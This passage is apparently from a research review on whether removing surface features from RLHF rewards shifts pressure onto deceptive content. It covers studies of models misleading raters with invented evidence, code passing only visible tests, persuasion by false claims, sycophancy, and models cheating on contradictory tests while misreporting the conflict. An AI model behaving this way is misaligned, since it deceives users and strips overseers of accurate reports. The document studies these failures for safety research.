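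| Code that passes only the visible tests | Success on every test the rater runs | Tests on inputs the rater didn't try |

Answers that mislead by leaving out facts may be the hardest to catch, because every sentence can pass a fact-check and the rater has to notice what is missing. A program's behavior, by contrast, is easy to observe, but only for the inputs someone tries. If a program sorts short lists correctly but fails on long ones, reformatting its code won't change either result.

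### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model better at using content to win approval for wrong answers. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

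The reading task used the QuALITY dataset. The model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. The programming task used the APPS dataset. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. Raters on both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

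Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two different rewards. One imitated human judgments of answers and arguments on this kind of task, and the other came from general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. This was meant to imitate the raters, who in a pilot wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

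| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of all answers (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these settings, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. False approval rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setting and 18.3 percentage points in programming (written as plain percentages in the abstract). Raters therefore accepted wrong answers 59% and 62% more often, respectively.

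Wen and colleagues computed false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions can't explain the increase. The raters didn't become careless either, as they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the increase, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

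In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotes from the text, and arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, revealing the error. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training therefore only had to make an existing habit more convincing. The KL penalty for that may be small, which would weaken the view that deception incurs a large one.

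In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a rater wrote, although the model had never seen them. The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. The trained model also avoided mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the rater was fooled by the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, but not by the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

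Such answers were also hard to detect automatically. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on their own trained model it did little better than chance.

Wen and colleagues didn't neutralize surface features, so their results don't show what neutralization does. Raters saw the answers as the models wrote them, so length, layout and tone could all have contributed to the extra approval. Some of the effect in programming probably came from presentation. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. A programmer can often untangle code without changing what it does, so poor readability is largely a surface feature, and rewriting might have made those errors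 easier to find. The study shows that training can exploit content when it can also exploit surface features. Someone would need to run the same training with and without the rewrite to test whether neutralizing surface features makes training exploit content more.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the misleading behavior came from a faulty setup. They found that the code for the reading task cut each passage to a small fraction of its length during training. They estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases, this left the policy too little text to determine the right answer. The reward model wasn't given any of the passage, so it couldn't check whether the policy's answer was right. In their own runs with the original code, the trained policies gave the same letter, either A or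 B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. In their summary, they attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but this result doesn't fit that explanation, because the new model or the new prompts had stopped the decline even with text missing. If the reward rises while accuracy stays near chance, the policy may still be learning to sound right.

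Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, and without human raters. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't test a corrected version. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters often can't check long documents either. The original paper doesn't mention this choice.

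The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models mislead people, and it means we can't infer much about other systems from the size of the effect. But the human measurements remain valid, since the raters had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The corrected run is also useful evidence about relocation. Its reward model could compare an argument with the text, and optimization pressure on content then produced better answers. In the original run, neither the policy nor the reward model could determine the truth, and the same kind of pressure made arguments sound better. This agrees with the best-of-100 example, where neutralization helped only if the score still rose with quality after style was removed. Everyday questions may resemble the corrected run, while questions about obscure sources or unpublished data may resemble the original.

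### Persuasion by number of claims

Experiments on political persuasion show more clearly which content convinces people, because researchers can tell a model what kind of argument to use. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

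The models followed one of eight randomly chosen instructions. The most effective, which told them to present facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

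Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

One part of the study used best-of-N selection. At each turn, a reward model trained to predict changes in opinion was used to select the reply with the highest predicted persuasion from at least 12 candidates. For two open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss is small, but choosing from a dozen candidates is also light optimization pressure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of a developer choosing the model, instructions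 and training purely for persuasion. The average conversation would contain 22.1 claims instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation would rise from about one to between six and seven.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. A reward based on persuasion would therefore favor invented facts about as much as real ones, which are often harder to find.

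In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. The debaters in the table had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coached condition, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

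| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate experiment with real money, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

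The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

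The number of claims can't fully explain the AI's lead. The coached debaters made about five claims per conversation, judging from the reported increase, and were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. A confident tone doesn't explain the lead either. The AI used fewer intensifying words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both didn't reduce its advantage.

Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones, and both were associated with similar amounts of persuasion. If raters behave like these listeners, plain text alone won't make them reward accuracy.

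People who rate answers may not behave like the listeners in a political persuasion study. A political position has no correct answer, so a change of opinion isn't a false approval, and nobody asked the listeners to check anything. The models also had instructions to persuade, which a chatbot in ordinary use doesn't have. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this fading matters less for training, which uses the rating a person gives on the spot.

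The slowed AI also gives a rough idea of how a length limit affects persuasion through content. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, because shorter messages have less room for claims, though slower replies may have contributed. Estimating total length as the average number of turns times the average message length gives about 1.9 claims per 100 words without the limit and 3.4 with it. This higher density suggests that pressure moved onto content, but the total number of claims fell by two-thirds, which suggests a real reduction. This model was only following instructions, and a policy trained under a length penalty might pack in still more claims per word.

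### Whether surface and content can be separated

A rewriter can easily remove Markdown without changing an answer's claims. Length is harder to neutralize, because a rewriter can start by deleting repetition but must eventually delete claims. Tone is harder still, because some of the words that set it also indicate how reliable the answer is.

"Water boils at 70 °C there" and "I think water boils at 70 °C there, but I'm not sure" differ in tone, but the second is also a weaker claim. Removing the hedges in a rewrite turns a guess into a flat statement, but if the rewrite keeps them, raters may still penalize them, as reward models do, and a policy can then win approval by dropping them.

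A rewrite that removes hedges destroys more information when the hedges track errors closely. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It hedges on 40 and gets 20 of those wrong, and it answers the other 60 plainly and gets 6 wrong. A reader with time to check 40 answers can check the hedged ones and find 20 of the 26 errors. Without the hedges, a reader who checks 40 answers at random will find only about 10.

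Warmth seems easier to separate from content than hedging, since a friendly sentence can state the same facts as a cold one. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth and content stay separate in training. They told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. Then they trained five language models to imitate the warmer replies.

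On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. This average on ordinary questions is below the 10 to 30 point increases mentioned in the abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. For example, one warm model sympathized with a user who was feeling low and then agreed that the Earth is flat.

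Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so they hadn't become less capable overall. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. Training on rewritten replies therefore doesn't in itself reduce accuracy.

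Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, which may be too few to detect occasional changes in meaning. Even if GPT-4o had changed the meaning of 2% of the replies, a random sample of 50 would include none of them about 36% of the time. A few softened corrections might then have taught the models to agree with users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest another explanation that doesn't require rewriting errors. In human writing, warmth often goes together with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns to be warm may also learn to avoid contradicting users.

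If that is right, style and substance can be separable in each answer but still connected in the model that writes it. Rewriting the flat-Earth reply in a cold style for the rater removes the sympathy but keeps the false agreement. Removing warmth from the reward could do more, because a policy with less incentive to be warm might also contradict users more often. The result for cold training makes this plausible and gives no sign that it would reduce accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, and they didn't test what happens when warmth no longer raises the reward.

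They also don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that warmth training makes models easier to talk into producing harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues saw no such change on their own safety test. Cheung and Yang then built training conversations in which the chatbot stays warm while calming a disagreeable user, and they report that this reduces the problem. If the same approach works for accuracy, then the link between warmth and false agreement comes from the training examples, and different examples could remove it.

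## When closing cheap channels makes deception rarer or easier to detect

One view is that a convincing false claim is harder to produce than a heading or a bold phrase, and easier for a reviewer to disprove than an undeserved air of authority. If both are true, neutralizing surface features reduces deception even though it leaves some ways to deceive open.

### A model of the cheapest route

Suppose a policy can win the same approval on any task by doing honest work, presenting a poor answer attractively, or inventing content, and that it always uses whichever method takes the least effort. In this illustration, with made-up numbers, honest work takes between 0 and 10 units of effort depending on the question's difficulty, with tasks spread evenly across that range. Attractive presentation always takes 2 units, and inventing content always takes 6.

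While presentation counts, honest work is the easiest option only on tasks where it takes less than 2 units of effort, so the policy deceives on the other 80%. After neutralization, it deceives only on the 40% of tasks where honest work takes more than 6 units. If reviewers catch some of the false content and the expected penalty is equivalent to 2 more units of effort, the share falls to 20%.

| Cheapest way to deceive | Its cost | Range of honest costs | Tasks with deception |
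|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive presentation | 2 | 0–10 | 80% |
| False content | 6 | 0–10 | 40% |
| False content with a detection penalty | 8 | 0–10 | 20% |
| False content, all costs halved | 3 | 0–5 | 40% |
| False content, only its own cost halved | 3 | 0–10 | 70% |

The last two rows represent a more capable model without a detection penalty. If honest work and fabrication both take half as much effort, deception stays at 40%, but if only fabrication gets easier, deception rises to 70%. The outcome depends on how much effort deception takes relative to honest work, so greater capability doesn't by itself favor either view.

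People could read this example in opposite ways, because neutralization halves deception, from 80% of tasks to 40%, but raises false content from zero to 40%. Total harm goes up if a fabricated answer does more than twice as much harm as an attractively presented poor one, or more than four times as much with the detection penalty.

The penalty may also apply to the wrong tasks. The policy fabricates where honest work is hardest, and reviewers probably find the same tasks hard to check. Suppose they can catch false content only on tasks where the difficulty of honest work is below 6. The policy was already honest on those tasks, so deception stays at 40%.

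### What cost means in training

A policy doesn't spend effort as a person does. For a policy, a costly behavior is one that the reference policy seldom produces, because the KL penalty charges for making it common. If all answers of one kind earn the same reward, the formula for the trained policy gives the ratio of deceptive to honest answers to a prompt:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(\text{deceptive})}{\pi^{*}(\text{honest})} = \frac{p_d}{p_h}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_d - r_h}{\beta}\right)$$

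Here $p_d$ and $p_h$ are the shares of deceptive and honest answers under the reference policy, and $r_d$ and $r_h$ are their rewards. Deceptive answers outnumber honest ones after training if

$$r_d - r_h > \beta \ln\frac{p_h}{p_d}$$

The right-hand side is how many more points of reward a deceptive answer needs than a correct one to come out ahead. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, gives a padded wrong answer 40% of the time and a convincing fabrication 0.2% of the time, with $\beta = 0.1$. The fabrication then needs to score 0.46 points more than the correct answer, while the padded answer comes out ahead even if it scores up to 0.07 points less. If a newer model fabricates convincingly ten times as often but is correct no more often, the lead the fabrication needs halves to 0.23 points.

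The cheapest-route model assumed that every route wins equal approval. Without that assumption, rarity and detection have different effects. If fabrications score higher than correct answers, rarity only delays them, because the score lead they need to overcome it shrinks along with $\beta$. But if detection is reliable enough to push a fabrication's score below a correct answer's, stronger optimization makes fabrication rarer still, so detection can protect at any level of optimization pressure.

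With four answers per prompt, as in the GRPO experiment on length, a fabrication that appears once in 10,000 answers would turn up for about one prompt in 2,500, so a short training run might never produce and reward it. But once the fabrication is rewarded, training makes it more common.

A policy can also learn to fabricate evidence gradually. It might round a figure up, then add a decimal place, then attribute the figure to a study, with each step common under the policy trained so far. The KL penalty still applies to the total change from the reference policy, but training no longer depends on sampling a rare output. Some models need little change. Wen and colleagues' reading model, for example, invented evidence before they trained it.

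### Gaming and lying as economic problems

Honest work can earn the highest total score even when some trick beats it on each individual measure. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers, and a teacher who sees only the two scores. An hour of cheating adds 3 units to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the teacher weights the scores equally and they rise in proportion to effort, studying adds 4 units an hour to the total, while either trick adds 3.

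To match an hour of studying, the student would need two-thirds of an hour of cheating plus two-thirds of an hour of copying, a total of 80 minutes, so the swap saves no time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever no swap saves time, some weighting of the scores makes studying the best choice. If a swap saves time, no grading scheme that rewards higher scores can make the student study. A weighted sum is therefore enough whenever any such scheme works.

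Removing a measure can make cheating more rewarding than studying. If the teacher stops counting homework, an hour of studying earns 2 units and an hour of cheating earns 3, so the student cheats. A developer could make the same mistake by neutralizing a feature that honest work raises, such as the length of a worked explanation. Neutralizing a feature that only tricks raise doesn't carry this risk.

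Adding a measure can help when tricks become more effective. Suppose each trick adds 5 units an hour instead of 3. Matching the results of an hour of studying then takes only 0.8 hours of trickery, and no weighting of the measures makes studying the best choice. Now add an oral exam, on which studying also adds 2 units and a separate trick adds 5. Matching all three results takes 1.2 hours, so the right weights can make studying the best choice again. Similarly, an honest answer passes several independent checks at once, while a deceptive one may need a different trick for each.

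This argument fails if one kind of deception can satisfy every criterion. A fluent fabrication might look as accurate, complete and well supported as a real answer while being easier to produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem then implies that no score based on those impressions can make honest work the best choice. The developer would need to check something else, such as whether the cited source exists.

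Later work changes some of these results. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a multi-round version by Harris and colleagues in which real improvement carries over to the next round but gaming doesn't. An evaluator can then encourage more kinds of good behavior. This probably helps less with trained policies, because a trick also carries over once the policy has learned it.

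*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes a version with many agents who turn effort into visible features differently, where nonlinear scoring can do better than any weighted sum. Reward modeling involves a similar problem, since the tricks that work for essays differ from those that work for code. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also allows for agents who don't fully understand how the evaluator judges them. That seems closer to training, where a policy learns about the reward only from the answers it tries.

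A higher cost of lying can also make lies smaller without making them rarer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who knows a true value and wants a receiver to believe it is higher. The cost may be the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying a report or a dislike of lying, and it rises faster the further a claim is from the truth. Small lies have almost no cost, so almost every sender exaggerates. Raising the cost brings claims closer to the truth, but no matter how high it is, the senders with the highest values all make the same top claims.

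A simplified version shows the pattern. Let the truth $t$ and the claim $m$ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the receiver believes whatever the sender claims. The sender chooses $m$ to maximize

$$b\,m - k\,(m - t)^2$$

A sender does best by exaggerating by $b/2k$. With $b = 0.4$ and $k = 1$, every sender adds 0.2, or claims the maximum if their true value is 0.8 or more. Doubling $k$ halves the exaggeration to 0.1, but just as many senders exaggerate. The cheapest-route model did not show this because it gave every deception the same fixed cost. A chatbot facing better reviewers might stop inventing clinical trials but still round 62% up to "about two-thirds".

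The receiver in Kartik's model expects exaggeration and discounts the sender's claims, so the sender doesn't systematically deceive anyone. Raters would have to learn to do the same, but the listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

A designer can also choose how much a manipulable signal counts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider cases such as a search engine that ranks websites by their text. The text reflects a site's real relevance, but also its owner's skill at search optimization:

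$$x = q + m\,w\,g$$

Here $q$ is the quality the designer wants to know, $g$ is the agent's gaming ability, $m$ is how easily agents can manipulate the signal and $w$ is the weight the designer gives it. The more the signal counts, the more they manipulate it. If $q$ and $g$ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives an average squared error of $(1-w)^2 + m^2w^4$. These are the errors for $m = 1$:

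| Weight on the signal | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best choice) | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (where repeated refitting settles) | 0.32 |
| 1 (trust it fully) | 1.00 |

Ignoring the signal is as bad as trusting it fully. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight from newly manipulated data, much as a developer might retrain a reward model on each new policy's answers, ends up at 0.68. Committing to 0.59 works better because it discourages manipulation, even though re-estimating from the data gathered at that weight would raise it to 0.74. As manipulation gets easier, the best weight falls toward zero without reaching it, and is one-third when $m$ is 3.

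This favors reducing the reward for length or hedging instead of removing it when those features are evidence of quality. Frankel and Kartik assume that without manipulation, the signal would equal what the designer wants to know, so their result gives no reason to reward triple spaces between words. They also suggest relying relatively more on signals that are hard to manipulate. For a chatbot's answer, one such signal might be whether a quotation appears in the cited source.

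### Whether raters catch false content

A detection penalty requires reviewers who catch false content. Most of the relevant experiments test ways to help a judge who knows less than the AI system. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. In *consultancy*, a single system argues for an answer the researchers chose, and that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, where the rater reads persuasive text and no opponent points out its flaws.

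In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had non-experts choose between true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no reliable change (51.3% to 48.8%).

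Accuracy in the debate group started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. If these judges had guessed after the debate, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain. They still chose the false statement 42% of the time. Combining several judges through weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

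The debate and consultancy groups in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) started closer together in accuracy. On claims about COVID-19, debate raised human accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Consultancy lowered accuracy most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, when judges held mainstream beliefs and the consultant disagreed with them.

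Results for fact-checking are less encouraging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked statements with help from an AI assistant, and the analysis covered cases where the assistant's confidence in its verdict was at most 62%. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than raters without help. Showing raters a debate or only search results neither helped nor hurt, possibly because they ignored what they saw.

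This is *over-reliance*. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines the term partly as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. When the same system supplies both the verdict and the evidence, the evidence can make a false verdict more convincing, even though it should help expose false content.

Raters can avoid that problem by looking for sources themselves, but *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that this can also mislead them. Participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and researched them online. One of the two groups also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Participants knew the system was usually right, so they may have looked mainly for confirmation.

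In another study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions, of which GPT-4 answered 75% correctly. Some participants read arguments for both possible answers before they discussed the question with GPT-4. Reading the arguments first had no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy where GPT-4 was wrong, which is what matters for catching false content. An improvement limited to those cases would be hard to see in the overall figure, because a gain of 8 points on a quarter of the questions adds only 2 points to the total.

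Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier, more optimistic results. They concluded that human judges had probably succeeded partly because of knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Debate helps AI judges, which much training relies on, less consistently than it helps people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also report two recent results on training with debate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

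*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of oversight in four games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap between overseer and AI system, but every method succeeded less often as the AI system grew stronger.

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, some models learn to write convincing proofs of both correct and wrong answers, while a verifier learns to tell the two apart. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used such training to make solutions easier to check for raters who had little time.

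Making answers easy to check can also make them less accurate, which the paper *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls a legibility tax. In the cost model, this tax makes honest work harder as well as deception. To avoid it, the paper does not change the model that solves the problem and trains a separate "faithful translator" to turn its solution into a checkable proof. A "sneaky translator" receives the right answer and argues for a wrong one.

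The paper proves that at equilibrium, the faithful translator represents the solution accurately and the verifier distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. In practice, training may not reach that equilibrium. The method also needs known correct answers to train the verifier, so it suits mathematics better than questions about obscure sources.

Several imperfect checks can be reliable together if their errors are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly. Suppose a properly done check passes 20% of false claims, and people make mistakes in 10% of checks and then accept the claim. A single check misses 28% of false claims, while three independent checks miss only about 2%. If all three fail on the same claims, though, they still miss 28%.

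### Deterring deception or making honesty pay

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested whether the prospect of an audit discourages cheating. They gave AI models 20 small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so a correct program couldn't pass them all. They told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. In half the runs, they added a note that a human auditor would review every change.

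The note had no reliable effect across the five models in the main experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, with or without it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without the note and 75% with it, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed. Ozer and Nti later added two more models. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time.

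Another addition to the instructions worked much better. It told the models that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, and that they could leave the test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs with this addition. In the cost model, the audit note makes deception riskier, while the permission adds an honest route to acceptance. But the addition also settled which instruction to follow, so some of the earlier cheating may have been a guess about what the user wanted. The experiment tested finished models, so it doesn't show what training under these conditions would produce.

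For rated answers, the equivalent would be a reward for an honest "I don't know". Suppose that in the cheapest-route model, such an admission takes 5 units, counting the approval it gives up. False content takes more than that on every task, so after neutralization the policy never deceives. Without neutralization, the policy still uses attractive presentation, which takes only 2 units, and deception stays at 80%. The reward for honesty therefore reduces deception only after neutralization. The drawback is that the policy now says "I don't know" on half of the tasks, including some it could have answered with more effort.

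### Visible tricks and their replacements

Developers can easily plot average length or the number of headings and see from a steep rise which feature the policy is exploiting. They have no similarly simple count for invented measurements or omitted trials. Neutralizing surface features could therefore reduce the total number of deceptive answers but increase the number that nobody notices.

Suppose, in the cheapest-route model, that developers notice 90% of the cases where presentation wins undeserved approval but only half of the fabrications. Before neutralization, the policy deceives on 80% of tasks, and developers miss the deception on 8% of all tasks. Afterwards, it deceives on 40% and they miss it on 20%. Unnoticed deception falls only if developers notice more than 80% of the fabrications. The experiments on raters don't measure that rate directly, but judges who still choose the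 false statement 42% of the time after a debate seem unlikely to reach it.

Some evidence supports this worry. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies studied by Michael and colleagues (2023) arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

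Most of the cheating in Ozer and Nti's experiment was also of the less obvious kind. In only 27 of 467 cheating runs did a model edit the test file, which a log of file changes would reveal. In the other 440, it wrote a program that passed the faulty test. In 34% of all cheating runs, the model recognized the conflict in its reasoning, but its report omitted the conflict or misrepresented the code. The instructions in every run forbade editing the test file, so the experiment can't show whether the ban pushed models towards the subtler method.

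Even when the replacement leaves traces, researchers may misread them. Lamparth and colleagues write that published work sometimes treats a shift to another bias as an isolated anomaly, a trade-off with capability, or noise in the judge.

The visibility objection is weaker for a person checking a single answer. The padded answer about Everest and a plain one can contain the same false claim, and a reviewer can't learn from the bullet points that water boils there at 70 °C. Neutralization therefore removes no useful warning for that reviewer, though it does remove one for the developer, who could see steadily growing answers as a sign that optimization had gone too far.

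Fabricated support can also make a false claim harder to disprove. Anyone can look up the boiling point in a minute, but establishing that no climbing team measured 85.3 °C in 1996 might take an hour, because a failed search could just mean that the source is obscure. If reviewers have little time, training would favor claims like this. Training directly against a detector carries a similar risk, since a policy can raise its reward either by becoming honest or by evading the detector. Reviewers can reduce the advantage of untraceable claims by giving no credit for sources they can't find, but this also penalizes some answers that cite real but obscure sources.

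## How to tell whether pressure was removed or relocated

Developers usually test a repaired reward by checking whether it picks the better answer more often on a benchmark, a fixed set of answers from other models. Passing this test doesn't show that the repair will hold up during training, because training changes which answers the chatbot gives, and the benchmark contains none of the new ones.

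### Why fixed answers can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can distinguish clean success, success with relocation, relocation without gain, and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them. It holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

Their proof changes only the chatbot, using four reference policies that differ in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their own answers. The true reward is quality, the proxy reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, and the repair subtracts length. The audit set, the rewards and the repair stay the same, so every audit score does too. But the correlations determine what training does after the repair removes length from the proxy reward.

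The table below applies the proof's rewards to invented correlations, with $\beta = 0.5$ and an audit set in which the three features are uncorrelated. Audit accuracy is how often the proxy reward favors the better of two audit answers.

| Chatbot | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Audit accuracy | Mean confidence | Mean quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
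| A | 0 | −0.3 | 70% → 75% | 2 → 2 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.3 | 70% → 75% | 1 → 2 | 1.4 → 2.0 | Success with relocation |
| C | −0.5 | 0.3 | 70% → 75% | 1 → 2 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Harmful relocation |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 70% → 75% | 2 → 2 | 2.6 → 2.0 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark shows the same improvement for all four chatbots, although two of them get worse. These outcomes depend partly on holding $\beta$ fixed. If the developer trained to the same KL distance before and after the repair, D's quality would rise slightly, from 2.60 to 2.68, while C's would still fall to 2.28.

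Ranking accuracy has another weakness, even when there is only one chatbot. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

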